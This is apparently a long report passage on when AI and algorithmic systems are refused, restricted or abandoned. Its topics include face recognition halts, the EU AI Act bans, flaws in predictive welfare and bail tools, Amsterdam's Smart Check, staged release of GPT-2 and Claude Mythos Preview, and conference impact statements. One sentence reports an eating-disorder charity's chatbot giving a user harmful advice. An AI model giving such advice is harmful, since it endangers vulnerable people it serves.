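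Barabas writes that "refusal is a beginning that starts with an end". She wants researchers who turn down a project to go on to address the injustice behind it. The usual reply is that courts and police will use such tools anyway, so conscientious people should make them less harmful. This argument is strong if the tool is certain to exist and researchers would improve it a lot, but weaker if their involvement makes the tool respectable enough for more courts to adopt it. Outsiders can rarely tell in advance which will happen.

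Researchers have also replied that refusing to do research leaves abuses unstudied. Kosinski and Wang say their results disturbed them and they spent a long time considering whether to publish. They went ahead because companies and governments were already using tools to infer intimate traits from faces, and they thought people deserved a warning. They add that their off-the-shelf methods gave no advantage to anyone who wanted to invade privacy. Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, partly accepted this justification but did not want it to become a routine excuse for intrusive papers.

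Researchers can study many abuses without building the systems they object to. Buolamwini and Gebru tested products that were already on sale, and Barabas's team studied the courts without scoring any defendants. But nobody outside a secret police force can test its software, and building something similar may be the only way to find out what it can do and warn people. Such a warning is most valuable the first time. After 2018, people already knew that dating photographs could reveal sexual orientation, so another paper with a slightly better classifier would have told potential victims little.

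### The halts by IBM, Amazon and Microsoft

In June 2020, during the protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, three large companies restricted their face recognition businesses within a few days of each other. MIT Technology Review described this as the culmination of two years of work by researchers and activists.

IBM told Congress that it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. But in 2023 it signed a contract worth about £54.7 million with the British government for a biometrics system that would include face matching for police and immigration officials. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system was not general-purpose and would not be used for mass surveillance.

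Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its software, Rekognition, and extended it indefinitely in 2021. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition to find images containing things like weapons and nudity. Amazon said the project did not breach the moratorium because the moratorium covered only police comparing faces in criminal investigations.

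Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until there was a national law to govern it. Of the three companies, Microsoft most clearly left the decision to legislators. Congress has not passed such a law, so Microsoft has kept the restriction. In 2024 it also prohibited American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition.

None of the three had been a leading supplier to American police, so they gave up little. Police kept buying from specialists such as Clearview AI, which had built its database by copying billions of photographs from the web. Some American cities and states went further than the companies. By 2023 more than 20 had banned or restricted police use of face recognition, according to Prospect, though some had since reversed those decisions.

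Microsoft also responded to the objection about invalid inference by announcing in 2022 that it would retire features meant to infer emotion, gender and age from faces. This meant withdrawing from general sale the gender classifier it had quickly improved four years earlier. Microsoft cited the lack of scientific consensus about what emotions are. A 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and other psychologists had found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and also scowl when they are not.

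### Whether computer vision research changed direction

Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and Abeba Birhane, who had earlier studied the values expressed in machine-learning papers, examined the uses of computer vision with other colleagues in a 2025 *Nature* paper. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, they analysed more than 19,000 papers from a long-running conference and more than 23,000 patents. They linked papers to the later patents that cited them, searched the texts automatically for signs of surveillance, and read a random sample closely.

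Nature Asia (2025) reports that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents in that sample involved extracting data about people. The number of papers linked to surveillance patents was five times as high in the 2010s as in the 1990s. The researchers also found that the language often obscured the technology's purpose. LatestLY quotes Birhane as saying that "object" has become an umbrella term that often means people.

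The fivefold rise partly reflects the field's growth, because the conference published far more papers in the 2010s than in the 1990s. Extracting data about people also covers much more than spying on them. A driverless car has to detect pedestrians to avoid hitting them, and the same method might appear in a patent for tracking shoppers. A patent also does not show that anyone built or used the invention. Even so, so much of the field's work involves detecting and analysing people that surveillance is hard to regard as a rare misuse of computer vision.

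The comparison shows that the field was moving towards surveillance in the decades before the letter to Springer and the companies' halts. It ends with the 2010s, so it cannot show whether they affected what researchers did afterwards.

### The European bans

The European Union turned some of the critics' objections into law. Sharma (2024) reports in *To Be, Or Not To Be?* that the first draft of the EU's AI Act, in 2021, mainly required companies that used emotion recognition to tell people about it. Campaigners argued that this would legitimise a practice with almost no scientific basis. They won a prohibition, but negotiators narrowed it.

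Article 5 of the final Act prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using AI systems to:

- infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons;
- categorise individuals by their biometric data to deduce their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation;
- create or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of images from the internet or CCTV;
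- predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics.

The Act also prohibits police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. They generally need prior permission from a court or an independent authority. Searching recorded footage remains legal under separate rules.

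These prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025 and were still in force in 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Gender is not on the list of forbidden inferences, so a company may still sell the kind of classifier that Buolamwini and Gebru tested. Sharma also points out that the Act gives police relatively open exemptions and does not cover software that predicts where crimes will happen.

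Sharma warns that critics who exaggerate a technology's powers help to advertise it, and recommends arguing mainly that such systems cannot work. That argument was effective in Europe, but legislators also had another reason for banning emotion recognition. In the Act's preamble, they cite both the weak science and the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and pupils. The ban would apply even to a reliable emotion detector.

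The Act deals with unequal error rates, the objection that companies found easiest to answer, through its requirements for high-risk systems, which include checking training data for bias. Most remote face identification is classed as high-risk, as is most emotion recognition outside work and education. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 for these systems.

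The Act also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. In Europe, a company may not sell a program that infers sexual orientation from faces, but the Act would not stop a university from repeating Wang and Kosinski's study, though data protection law might.

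## Predictive systems in public services: what gets a system stopped

The EU's AI Act prohibits predicting crime from someone's personality alone, but public agencies still make many other predictions about people. Many American courts use a program called COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program helps officials decide which families to investigate for mistreating a child.

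Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, use the term "predictive optimisation" for cases where a developer uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future and an agency or company makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. The term does not cover software that applies rules an official wrote, or an essay grader that copies teachers' past marks. It also does not cover predictive policing that sends patrols to places, because the decision is not about an individual.

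Officials have good reasons to want predictive systems. Written rules are crude, and human judgement is slow and inconsistent. A model can use far more information than a rule can, and its developer has to state exactly what it should predict.

### Seven flaws

Wang and colleagues argue that seven flaws recur in these systems, and that engineers cannot remove the flaws without making the systems much less attractive.

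A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A forecast of rain is reason enough to take an umbrella, and taking it doesn't change the weather. But a judge who sets high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend may make reoffending more likely. Extra tutoring won't help a student who is about to drop out because of a move to another city.

Developers often can't measure what the agency cares about. Courts want to know about future crime, but the data are records of arrests. Critics found the same problem in the Harrisburg software for predicting criminality. The health company Optum used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were, which misjudges people who have had trouble getting care.

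The people in a model's training data also differ from the people it is used to score. The developers of another pre-trial tool, the Public Safety Assessment, used 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use the tool, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases, so the scores overstate the danger and courts detain too many people.

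Many events in people's lives are hard to predict. The risk-assessment tool COMPAS had access to 137 pieces of information about each defendant, yet people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending just as accurately. A simple formula using only two pieces of information did nearly as well.

Some differences in a model's error rates between groups are mathematically unavoidable. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 defendants, a model flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In one group 500 people will reoffend, so the model flags 500, including 200 who won't. In the other group 200 will reoffend, so it flags 200, including 80 who won't. A flagged person is equally likely to reoffend in either group, but the model wrongly flags 40% of the people in the first group who won't reoffend, and only 10% in the second. Unless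 the groups reoffend at the same rate or the model is perfect, a developer has to choose which kind of equality to give up.

People need a way to challenge mistakes, which means agencies have to explain decisions, show people their data and pay staff to hear appeals. This uses up the savings agencies hoped for. Wang and colleagues studied eight widely used systems, and none seemed to give people an adequate way to challenge mistakes.

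People change their behaviour once they know what improves their score in a model. American transplant officials once considered giving kidneys to the patients predicted by a model to live longest with them. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of a transplant, and so less reason to look after their kidneys. This was one reason the proposal failed.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

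The best evidence on the limits of prediction comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. It used data on 4,242 families from a long-running study of American children born around 2000, with nearly 13,000 variables describing each family from the child's birth to age nine. The organisers asked teams to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. Teams saw the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest.

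The organisers scored 160 teams on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They did only slightly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple formula with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

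About 2,000 families is a small training set for machine learning, and six years is a long way to predict ahead. A court predicting only the next few months, or a welfare office with tax records, might do better. AI has also improved a lot since 2020, but a better method can't find information that the data don't contain. In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues reported on interviews with 40 of the families and concluded that many such outcomes would stay unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms. A score of 0.05 could still help an agency decide whom to offer help first, but it is a very weak basis for taking a child from a parent.

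### Who has to prove what

Wang and colleagues looked for all seven flaws in all eight systems and found at least some evidence in each of the 56 combinations. In more than half, the evidence was only partial or circumstantial, which they attribute largely to companies' secrecy. They conclude that new systems will probably have the same flaws, so people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise, and they offer 27 questions for the developer to answer. This presumption is the strong version of the burden of proof, although they relax it when little is at stake, as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday.

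Their argument is mainly a functionality objection, because it tests systems against developers' own promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They deliberately left out objections to criminal justice as a whole, since an official in charge of one program can easily dismiss those as someone else's problem. This makes their argument hard to evade, but a system that kept its promises would pass the test. They also make the deliberative point that these systems move decisions about values from public representatives to technical staff and vendors.

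The usual reply is that people would otherwise make these decisions, and people make errors too. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, cites the best-known evidence for this, a 2018 study of bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. In their simulation, an algorithm that chose which defendants to jail could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime, while also reducing racial disparities. In their New York data, "crime" mostly meant failing to turn up in court, so the 24.7% figure has the measurement problem that Wang and colleagues describe.

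A simulation also assumes that judges do what the algorithm recommends. When Kentucky introduced risk scores, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed urban ones.

Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a particular crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. People thought even a short time in jail was so bad that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify defendants who pose such a risk. This is compatible with Kleinberg's result, because an algorithm can be better than judges at selecting whom to jail and still not be accurate enough to justify jailing them.

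Narayanan, one of Wang's co-authors, thinks researchers have mostly answered a narrower question. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones, and many papers on how to define and measure fairness followed. He asks whether COMPAS would have been just without that gap, since it would still have helped to jail people for crimes they had not committed. Fairness appealed to computer scientists because it gave them a clean mathematical problem, and to vendors because a bias audit was less threatening than reform.

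He does credit the fairness movement with some successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a program that marked down women's CVs. Some researchers have treated the gap between predictions and decisions as a technical problem. Liu and colleagues' *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) surveys methods for estimating whom an intervention would help, rather than who is at risk.

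### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check was a program for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. It only partly fits the definition of predictive optimisation, because it learned from investigators' verdicts on past cases rather than from later events in people's lives. But the city disclosed enough for outsiders to trace its history from proposal to end.

Amsterdam city staff began designing a model to select welfare applicants for investigation in 2019. Investigators could demand applicants' bank records and visit their homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped the model would pick out fewer people and find more errors, and expected it to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of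 debt collection.

The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city wrote that staff would check every flagged application and that a person would make the final decision.

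The city first showed the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, in autumn 2021, and dropped some variables in response to its comments. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It considered scoring every applicant "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, doubted that it was legitimate to judge people's future behaviour from data about the past. A more accurate system would have answered only part of these objections.

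The city tested the model on recent applications, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones, which suggests a bias against non-Dutch applicants. But 39.6% of the Dutch applicants it flagged were flagged wrongly, compared with 33.3% of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged, which suggests a bias against Dutch ones. The city used the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, and the gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared.

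In mid-2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to the training data. More than half of the cases in that data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have fixed the over-flagging, but it is harder to explain why the bias reversed.

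The project team wanted another year, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a different account, in which the pilot had positive results and the city council's concerns ended the project. Lighthouse Reports' analysis of the city's own figures contradicts the claim of positive results. The concerns probably did matter, because they made a bad result politically dangerous. But the Participation Council had raised them 20 months earlier without stopping the project, and the city would probably have kept the model if it had worked.

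Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that the city went back to caseworkers who had biases of their own. The city's analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living and its own distrust of claimants. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

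### Campaigns, courts and costs

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 16 of them outside the United States. In 24 cases at least one organisation had given up the system. They describe six stages, which can overlap, repeat or be missing:

- Discovery: people learn that a system exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for more than a year before the public heard of it.
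- Diagnosis: critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups, researchers and nurses worked out how a proposed algorithm would change the home care of 1,200 patients.
- Dissemination: critics publicise what they have found. Oregon decided to drop a child welfare tool two weeks after an Associated Press story, although the pilot had been running for four years.
- Dialogue: the owner responds, often with a denial. When a woman described harmful advice from an American eating disorder charity's chatbot, a senior member of its staff accused her of lying, then took it back.
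- Decision: the owner keeps, repairs or abandons the system, or a court or regulator forces it to stop.
- Death: the system shuts down, but its effects may continue. Most owners never reconsidered the decisions they had already made with it.

Most owners who gave up a system did so voluntarily. Courts and regulators could force the others to stop, but this usually took years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut disabled people's care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before winning a settlement. Owners often repaired a system instead of abandoning it. Epic, an American health software company, rebuilt its program for predicting sepsis after outside researchers found that it worked much worse than claimed.

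Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public documents, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for campaigns. Their method also misses projects that end quietly. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, tried to include such projects. They reviewed academic papers, journalism and industry reports, and identified six groups of factors that lead organisations to abandon AI systems or never build them. They then looked for these factors in a public database of AI incidents and in a survey of people who work on AI. Neither the database nor the survey was limited to public services.

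The database had 2,109 entries, of which 91 described an abandoned system. The 28 survey respondents reported 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and five that had continued but that they thought should have stopped. Most cases involved several factors. Chappidi and Singh's text and summary table give different figures for some of the database counts, so those counts appear here as ranges.

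| Factor | Database: 91 abandoned | Survey: 12 abandoned | Survey: 5 continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 | 0 |
| Feedback from users, staff or the public | 45–48 | 6 | 2 |
| Law and regulation | 37–38 | 1 | 0 |
| Problems during development | 23–26 | 11 | 3 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Priorities and politics within the organisation | 3–10 | 8 | 1 |

The two sources give almost opposite pictures, partly because their cases were collected differently. The database exists to record harm, and 77 of its 91 abandoned systems were already in use. The survey is very small and relied on volunteers from professional networks, but it includes projects that no journalist would have heard of. One team gave up on identifying high-risk fishing operations because it could not get reliable data on which ships had broken the law. Other teams found it cheaper or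 easier to buy an existing product.

The stated reason for stopping a system is not always the only one. Critics said that Stanford University's language model Alpaca produced misinformation, but a university spokesperson cited the cost of running it. Cost also tends to be a temporary reason. Several people in the survey said that their organisation might return to a project if it had more time or staff. Similarly, the objection that a system doesn't work no longer applies once the system improves. Critics who want a system stopped permanently need an objection that would still apply if the organisation had a bigger budget.

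### Discussing it before development

Most people in Chappidi and Singh's survey said their organisation had no formal process for deciding whether to build something. Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed people at American public agencies about how they choose AI tools. They found that pressure from outside organisations strongly influenced the choice, and that frontline workers had different concerns from people with more power. They also found that most toolkits for responsible AI assume someone has already decided to build the system.

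Researchers have tried to move this discussion earlier. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, proposed questions about whether a prediction task is legitimate and whether the data can support it. In 2024 Kawakami and colleagues published the Situate AI Guidebook, designed with four public agencies and three community groups. Staff can use it to work through a proposed system's purpose, its legal and social effects, the limits of the data, and who will oversee the system.

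Such a discussion would not always end in refusal. Jimin Mun and colleagues asked 295 members of the public to imagine uses of AI and consider what would happen if nobody developed them. Participants' views on the effects of not developing a use helped predict whether they wanted it developed. Many were wary of treating technology as the answer to social problems, but they also worried about losing benefits, which a discussion of only the harms of building would leave out.

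A discussion before development, even one that raises good questions, can stop a project only if someone other than its sponsor has the power to reject it. Amsterdam carried out impact assessments and consulted claimants, but the Participation Council could only advise, and it first saw the plan two years after the work began. Elected city councillors heard about Smart Check only in the month when the pilot was due to start. In February 2024 the city government withdrew the ordinance that governed the Participation Council, after an evaluation found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

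An early veto might have left the biases of Amsterdam's caseworkers hidden, because the city measured them only to compare them with a model. But the city could have audited its caseworkers without building anything, and it could have looked from the start for people who were missing out on welfare, as de Zwart suggested.

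## Restraint in publication and impact statements at AI conferences

The welfare claimants who objected to Amsterdam's Smart Check had no power to stop it. AI researchers have more control over their work, and since 2019 some have responded to critics by creating checks on it. Companies have held models back, conferences have required authors to write about the harm their papers might cause, and Stanford University has required researchers to discuss possible harms before it funds them.

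### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on about eight million web pages to continue whatever text a user typed. Researchers often published a new model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone could run it, but OpenAI at first published only a small version of GPT-2. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse.

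According to Hagendorff's *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019), OpenAI then released a model with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the gaps between releases gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Partner universities studied how easily the generated text fooled people and how someone might misuse it.

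In August OpenAI said it planned to release the largest model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. OpenAI was allowing time to look for harm, but it had not committed to proving the model safe before releasing it.

Some critics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had also released a similar model, Grover, in stages. Others complained that OpenAI was closing off science, because outsiders who could not run the model could not check OpenAI's claims about it or look for flaws that OpenAI had missed.

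The third objection was that other people could easily build the same thing. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full-size model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. For the last three months of OpenAI's staged release, anyone could download a close equivalent of the model it was withholding.

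Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended its restraint over GPT-2 by saying that AI researchers would one day need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating one. His argument did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. It is a reasonable case for practising restraint, but if critics see the practice as a publicity stunt, people may be less likely to believe the next warning.

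When it released the full model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead. It admitted that it could not know about every threat and that motivated people could copy such models without its help. Hagendorff doubted that OpenAI's monitoring for misuse was reliable, because it concentrated on online communities and would miss anyone who kept their plans private.

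The lack of visible misuse is equally consistent with the delay having helped and with GPT-2 having been too incoherent to be of much use to a propagandist. The fear of misuse was better founded for later models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence operations using its models, though it did not think they had gained much of an audience.

Staged release also depends on keeping the unreleased parts of a system secret. Stability AI, a British company, tried it in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, first letting people use the model on a website and leaving publication of the parameters for a later stage. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked the parameters 12 days later.

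### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the general public. The model was extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen large companies and organisations, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix the flaws before other people had equally capable models.

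Anthropic had better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. OpenAI was predicting what people might do with fluent text, whereas Anthropic could point to particular flaws and the programs that exploited them. Anthropic also kept the model on servers it controlled, so it could monitor how customers used the model and cut off their access. Hagendorff discussed this kind of arrangement in 2019 and thought it would reduce misuse but not prevent it.

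The biggest difference is that people with early access to Mythos Preview could use the time to patch software. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because engineers can quickly write and distribute a patch. AI that manipulates people exploits weaknesses in society, such as readers' willingness to believe fake news, that engineers can't fix with a patch. On this reasoning, a few months' delay was much more useful with Mythos Preview than with GPT-2.

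However, both companies decided alone. Anthropic chose which organisations could protect themselves first, and a small software firm or a foreign hospital had no say. Like OpenAI, it also gained from the publicity. A precautionary critic might accept a company deciding alone because it allows a quick response, but a deliberative critic would ask why a company should choose who is protected first.

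### The NeurIPS experiment

Neither company needed a conference's permission to release its model, but academic researchers usually need conferences to accept their papers. In 2018 Brent Hecht of Northwestern University and several colleagues proposed using this requirement to make researchers consider harm. They wanted peer reviewers to insist that papers discuss all reasonable effects on society, good and bad. If the bad effects seemed to outweigh the good, the paper would also have to discuss what could be done about them.

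In December 2019, researchers at NeurIPS presented software that generated a picture of someone's face from a recording of their voice. Reviewers had accepted the work, but Alex Hanna, a sociologist then at Google, objected that it treated gender as a biological measurement, would probably work worse for transgender people and could be used for surveillance. Hanna thought this line of research "shouldn't exist". Rita Singh, one of the senior researchers, replied that thousands of papers divide their results by gender, but later said she could see why the pictures might disturb people.

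In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering benefits and harms. The organisers told authors that reviewers would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. Researchers submitting theoretical work could write that it had no foreseeable consequences for society.

The conference also set up a separate ethics review. Technical reviewers flagged a few dozen of roughly 9,500 submissions, and ethics reviewers examined the thirteen that were strong enough technically to be considered further. The organisers rejected four for ethical reasons, about one in 2,400 of all submissions. They accepted seven on condition of changes, such as discussing risks more fully or removing a troublesome dataset.

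In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory impact statement with a checklist. Authors answered many questions, on topics such as statistics and code, including whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society, and they could answer no. Reviewers raised concerns more readily than in the first year and flagged a few hundred of some 9,100 submissions, but the ethics reviewers mostly recommended revisions.

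NeurIPS still uses a checklist and rejects papers that omit it without reviewing them. Authors must say whether they discuss positive and negative effects and whether they have put safeguards on models or data with a high risk of misuse. They can answer that a question does not apply if they explain why.

ICML, the other conference whose papers Birhane and colleagues studied, has instead required an impact statement since 2024. But its instructions, including those for 2026, offer authors with nothing unusual to report a ready-made sentence stating that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". An author can meet the requirement by copying this sentence, without having thought about the work's consequences.

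### What authors wrote

Researchers have studied the impact statements written under the 2020 requirement. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a sample of 300. Authors wrote about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but varied greatly in how specific they were and how sure they sounded. Some named a group of people who might suffer and explained how, while others said only that any technology can be misused. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found that authors were more willing to discuss benefits than harms. They also found that engagement differed between subjects, with theorists more likely to say that the question did not apply to them.

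Even so, this was a large change from the earlier papers that Birhane and colleagues had studied, which almost never mentioned possible harm. Some authors welcomed the chance to discuss it. Others resented the requirement, and one of them compared it in a survey to writing fiction.

The joke is partly fair. Someone who proves that an algorithm converges faster has no special knowledge of how employers or police forces will use it in ten years, and a reviewer has no way to tell whether the author's guess is a good one. The complaint is much weaker when the application is in the paper's title, as with software that turns voices into faces.

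It is hard to find an author who gave up a project because of an impact statement. Authors generally write the statement when they have finished the work and want to publish it, which is too late to affect whether they start. Both studies also looked only at accepted papers, so they could not have included abandoned projects. In 2023 Kimberly Do and colleagues reported on interviews with 20 computer scientists, who generally agreed that considering unintended consequences was important but rarely did it. They had no formal process for it, and their careers depended on publishing quickly.

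The best-known researcher to stop his work over its consequences was Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, a popular program for detecting objects in images. He announced in February 2020 that he had given up computer vision research because of its military uses and its effects on privacy. He had been raising these concerns in print since 2018, and he stopped before anyone had written an impact statement for NeurIPS. His case shows that thinking about consequences can persuade a researcher to stop, even when no conference requires it.

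Conference rules also miss a lot of research. Companies need not submit their work to a conference, and OpenAI never published its GPT-2 paper at one. Academics can post a paper online before any reviewer has seen it. If a conference then rejects it, they lose some prestige, but the paper is already public.

### Stanford's review before funding

American universities have long had boards that review research on human subjects, but under federal rules, these boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. For example, a board would check that volunteers had agreed to have their voices recorded, but not ask what police might do with software built with the recordings. Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Stanford designed the Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap, and described its first year in a 2021 paper.

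Researchers applying for certain AI grants at Stanford write a short account of the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. Academics from several disciplines read it and may ask for more. Stanford does not release the money until the researchers complete this process, so they have a strong reason to take it seriously while their plans are still easy to change.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the researchers' failure to involve some people, misuse of the results, and unrepresentative datasets. Of the 26 researchers who answered a survey, 15 (58%) said the review had influenced their project's design. With so few answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. All 26 were willing to go through the review again.

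These results are much better than any shown for impact statements, but the researchers were judging the effect on their own work and knew they might apply for the same grants again. Bernstein and colleagues did not compare the projects with similar unreviewed ones. The panel also eventually cleared all 41 proposals. The panel asks researchers how they will reduce a risk, which improves projects but assumes that they should go ahead. Hanna's objection to the voice software would not fit easily into such a process, because no change to the design would have met it.

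### Whether some knowledge is better left alone

Hagendorff uses the term "forbidden knowledge" for knowledge that people consider too dangerous, sensitive or taboo to produce or share. People may forbid it because of its subject, as religions have done, or because getting it would require, for example, a cruel experiment. He is concerned only with knowledge that would have harmful consequences once available.

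Researchers can choose how much to release: an idea, a rough description of the method, the training data, the trained model, the full code or a finished product. Each makes misuse easier than the last. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm published an outline of Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, but withheld the code to protect online poker. Withholding details makes a system harder to copy, which keeps out people with little skill but does less to stop a government or a rich company.

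Withdrawing a system after release is not an effective way to stop its use. The makers of DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of women into fake nudes, stopped selling it soon after its launch in 2019, but people could still use it on other websites.

The most popular argument against restraint is that if one researcher does not do the work, someone else will. One of Hagendorff's two answers is that good and bad behaviour both spread from person to person, so a researcher who refuses sets an example that others may follow. The studies he cites include work on solar panels and sustainable diets. Neighbours have no reason to compete over solar panels, but a laboratory that sees a rival hold back may hurry to publish first. His evidence therefore supports the point better among colleagues who share norms than among competitors.

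His other answer is that breakthroughs are not inevitable. At most, the argument shows that others might do the work. Suppose that publishing a method would do 100 units of harm and 60 of good, and that there is an 80% chance that somebody else will publish it soon anyway. A researcher who publishes it then adds, on average, only 20 units of harm and 12 of good, so publishing is still a mistake. The chance that others will publish makes the decision matter less, but it doesn't change which choice is better. It also doesn't reduce the credit the researcher gets for being first.

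The argument that someone else would do the work anyway is a good one when the researcher would do it differently, for instance by warning the people at risk. Kosinski and Wang defended their study of sexual orientation and faces on these grounds. Hagendorff thought they were naive to hope for a society so tolerant that exposing people's sexual orientation would do no harm, and wanted more caution about publishing this kind of research.

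Hagendorff does not want to restrict basic research, since most machine learning has countless uses. He concludes that limits should apply to how researchers share their findings, not to legitimate research questions. Yet he also says that in some areas, where nobody can repair the damage, researchers are ethically required to refrain from either publishing the work or doing it. He does not fully reconcile these two positions. He also admits that others will often make the same discovery eventually, so societies need to prepare for it whatever researchers decide.

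In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 59% of the AI researchers surveyed supported review before publication for work that might do harm. Mathematicians may be less open to such checks. Hagendorff quotes a typical answer from mathematicians asked what they would do with an algorithm that broke encryption: they would put it online immediately, because "It's my right to publish whatever mathematical work I do."

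### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

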